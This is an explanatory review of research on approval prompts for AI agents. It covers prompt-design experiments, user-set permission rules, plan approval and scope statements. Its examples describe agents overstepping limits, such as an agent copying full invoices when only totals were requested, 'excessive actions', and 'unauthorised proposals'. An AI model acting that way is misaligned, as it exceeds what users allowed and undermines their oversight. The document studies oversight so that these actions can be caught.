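An approval prompt can be accurate and still leave out a fact the user needs to decide correctly. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file called report.csv, and several steps later asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

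In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four prompt designs on requests of this kind. Eighty volunteers, 20 per design, made 12 decisions each. Volunteers given the fullest design read in a plain-language summary that the attachment came from the raw invoices and would go to the auditor. The summary left out whether this broke the user's instructions.

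| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | d' | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 8% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 13% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24% | 14% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

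More information made people better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and also more likely to refuse both. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The summary's contribution is less certain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were about 8 percentage points lower in the last row than in the row before it, but the difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from 20 points fewer to 4 points more.

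Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, so participants had good reason to read carefully. The summaries they saw were also always correct. Hossain and colleagues tested the software that would have to produce these summaries in practice, and it detected 89% of violations. Some harmful requests would therefore reach a real user without the fact that shows they are harmful.

Fuller prompts also take longer. At 33 seconds each, a hundred take 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the short version. A programmer is unlikely to spend an hour a day reading prompts that are nearly all harmless, so the better design probably requires far fewer prompts.

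Letting users set rules in advance is one way to reduce the number of prompts. A third group in Yan's experiment first chose, for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, whether the assistant could always do it, never do it or do it only with permission. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Each person saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but participants approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw. Setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is imperfect, because this group never saw the actions covered by their "always" and "never" rules, and Yan recruited some of its members separately. But the group also blocked fewer excessive actions overall, and the result was similar among those assigned at random.

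Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends interrupting people only for high-risk actions, showing them the likely consequences, and usually blocking the action if nobody answers in time. It also warns against letting a language model alone decide which actions are risky if the model has read the same untrusted material as the agent. This is advice rather than evidence, though it fits the experiments on prompt design.

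Approving a plan is another way to replace many small decisions with one larger one. In Claude Code, the user can edit a plan before approving it and then let the work continue in auto mode. The 39% rejection rate shows that people often disagree with plans, but it doesn't measure whether they notice dangerous steps. A plan can also leave out the detail that makes a command dangerous. "Delete the old branches", for example, could mean deleting copies on the user's own computer or versions that the whole team shares.

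Stating the limits before the work starts may prevent more harm than a better approval prompt later. Yang and colleagues added a statement to the 128 tasks specifying whose files or jobs the agent could change, in which part of the system and for which project, then had three companies' agents repeat the tasks. None of the 384 runs produced an unauthorised proposal. But the researchers derived the statements from the answer key, so they knew exactly which limits mattered. A programmer has to think of those limits before seeing what the agent will try. Reviewing the agent's plan might help, especially if the agent had to list whose files it would change.
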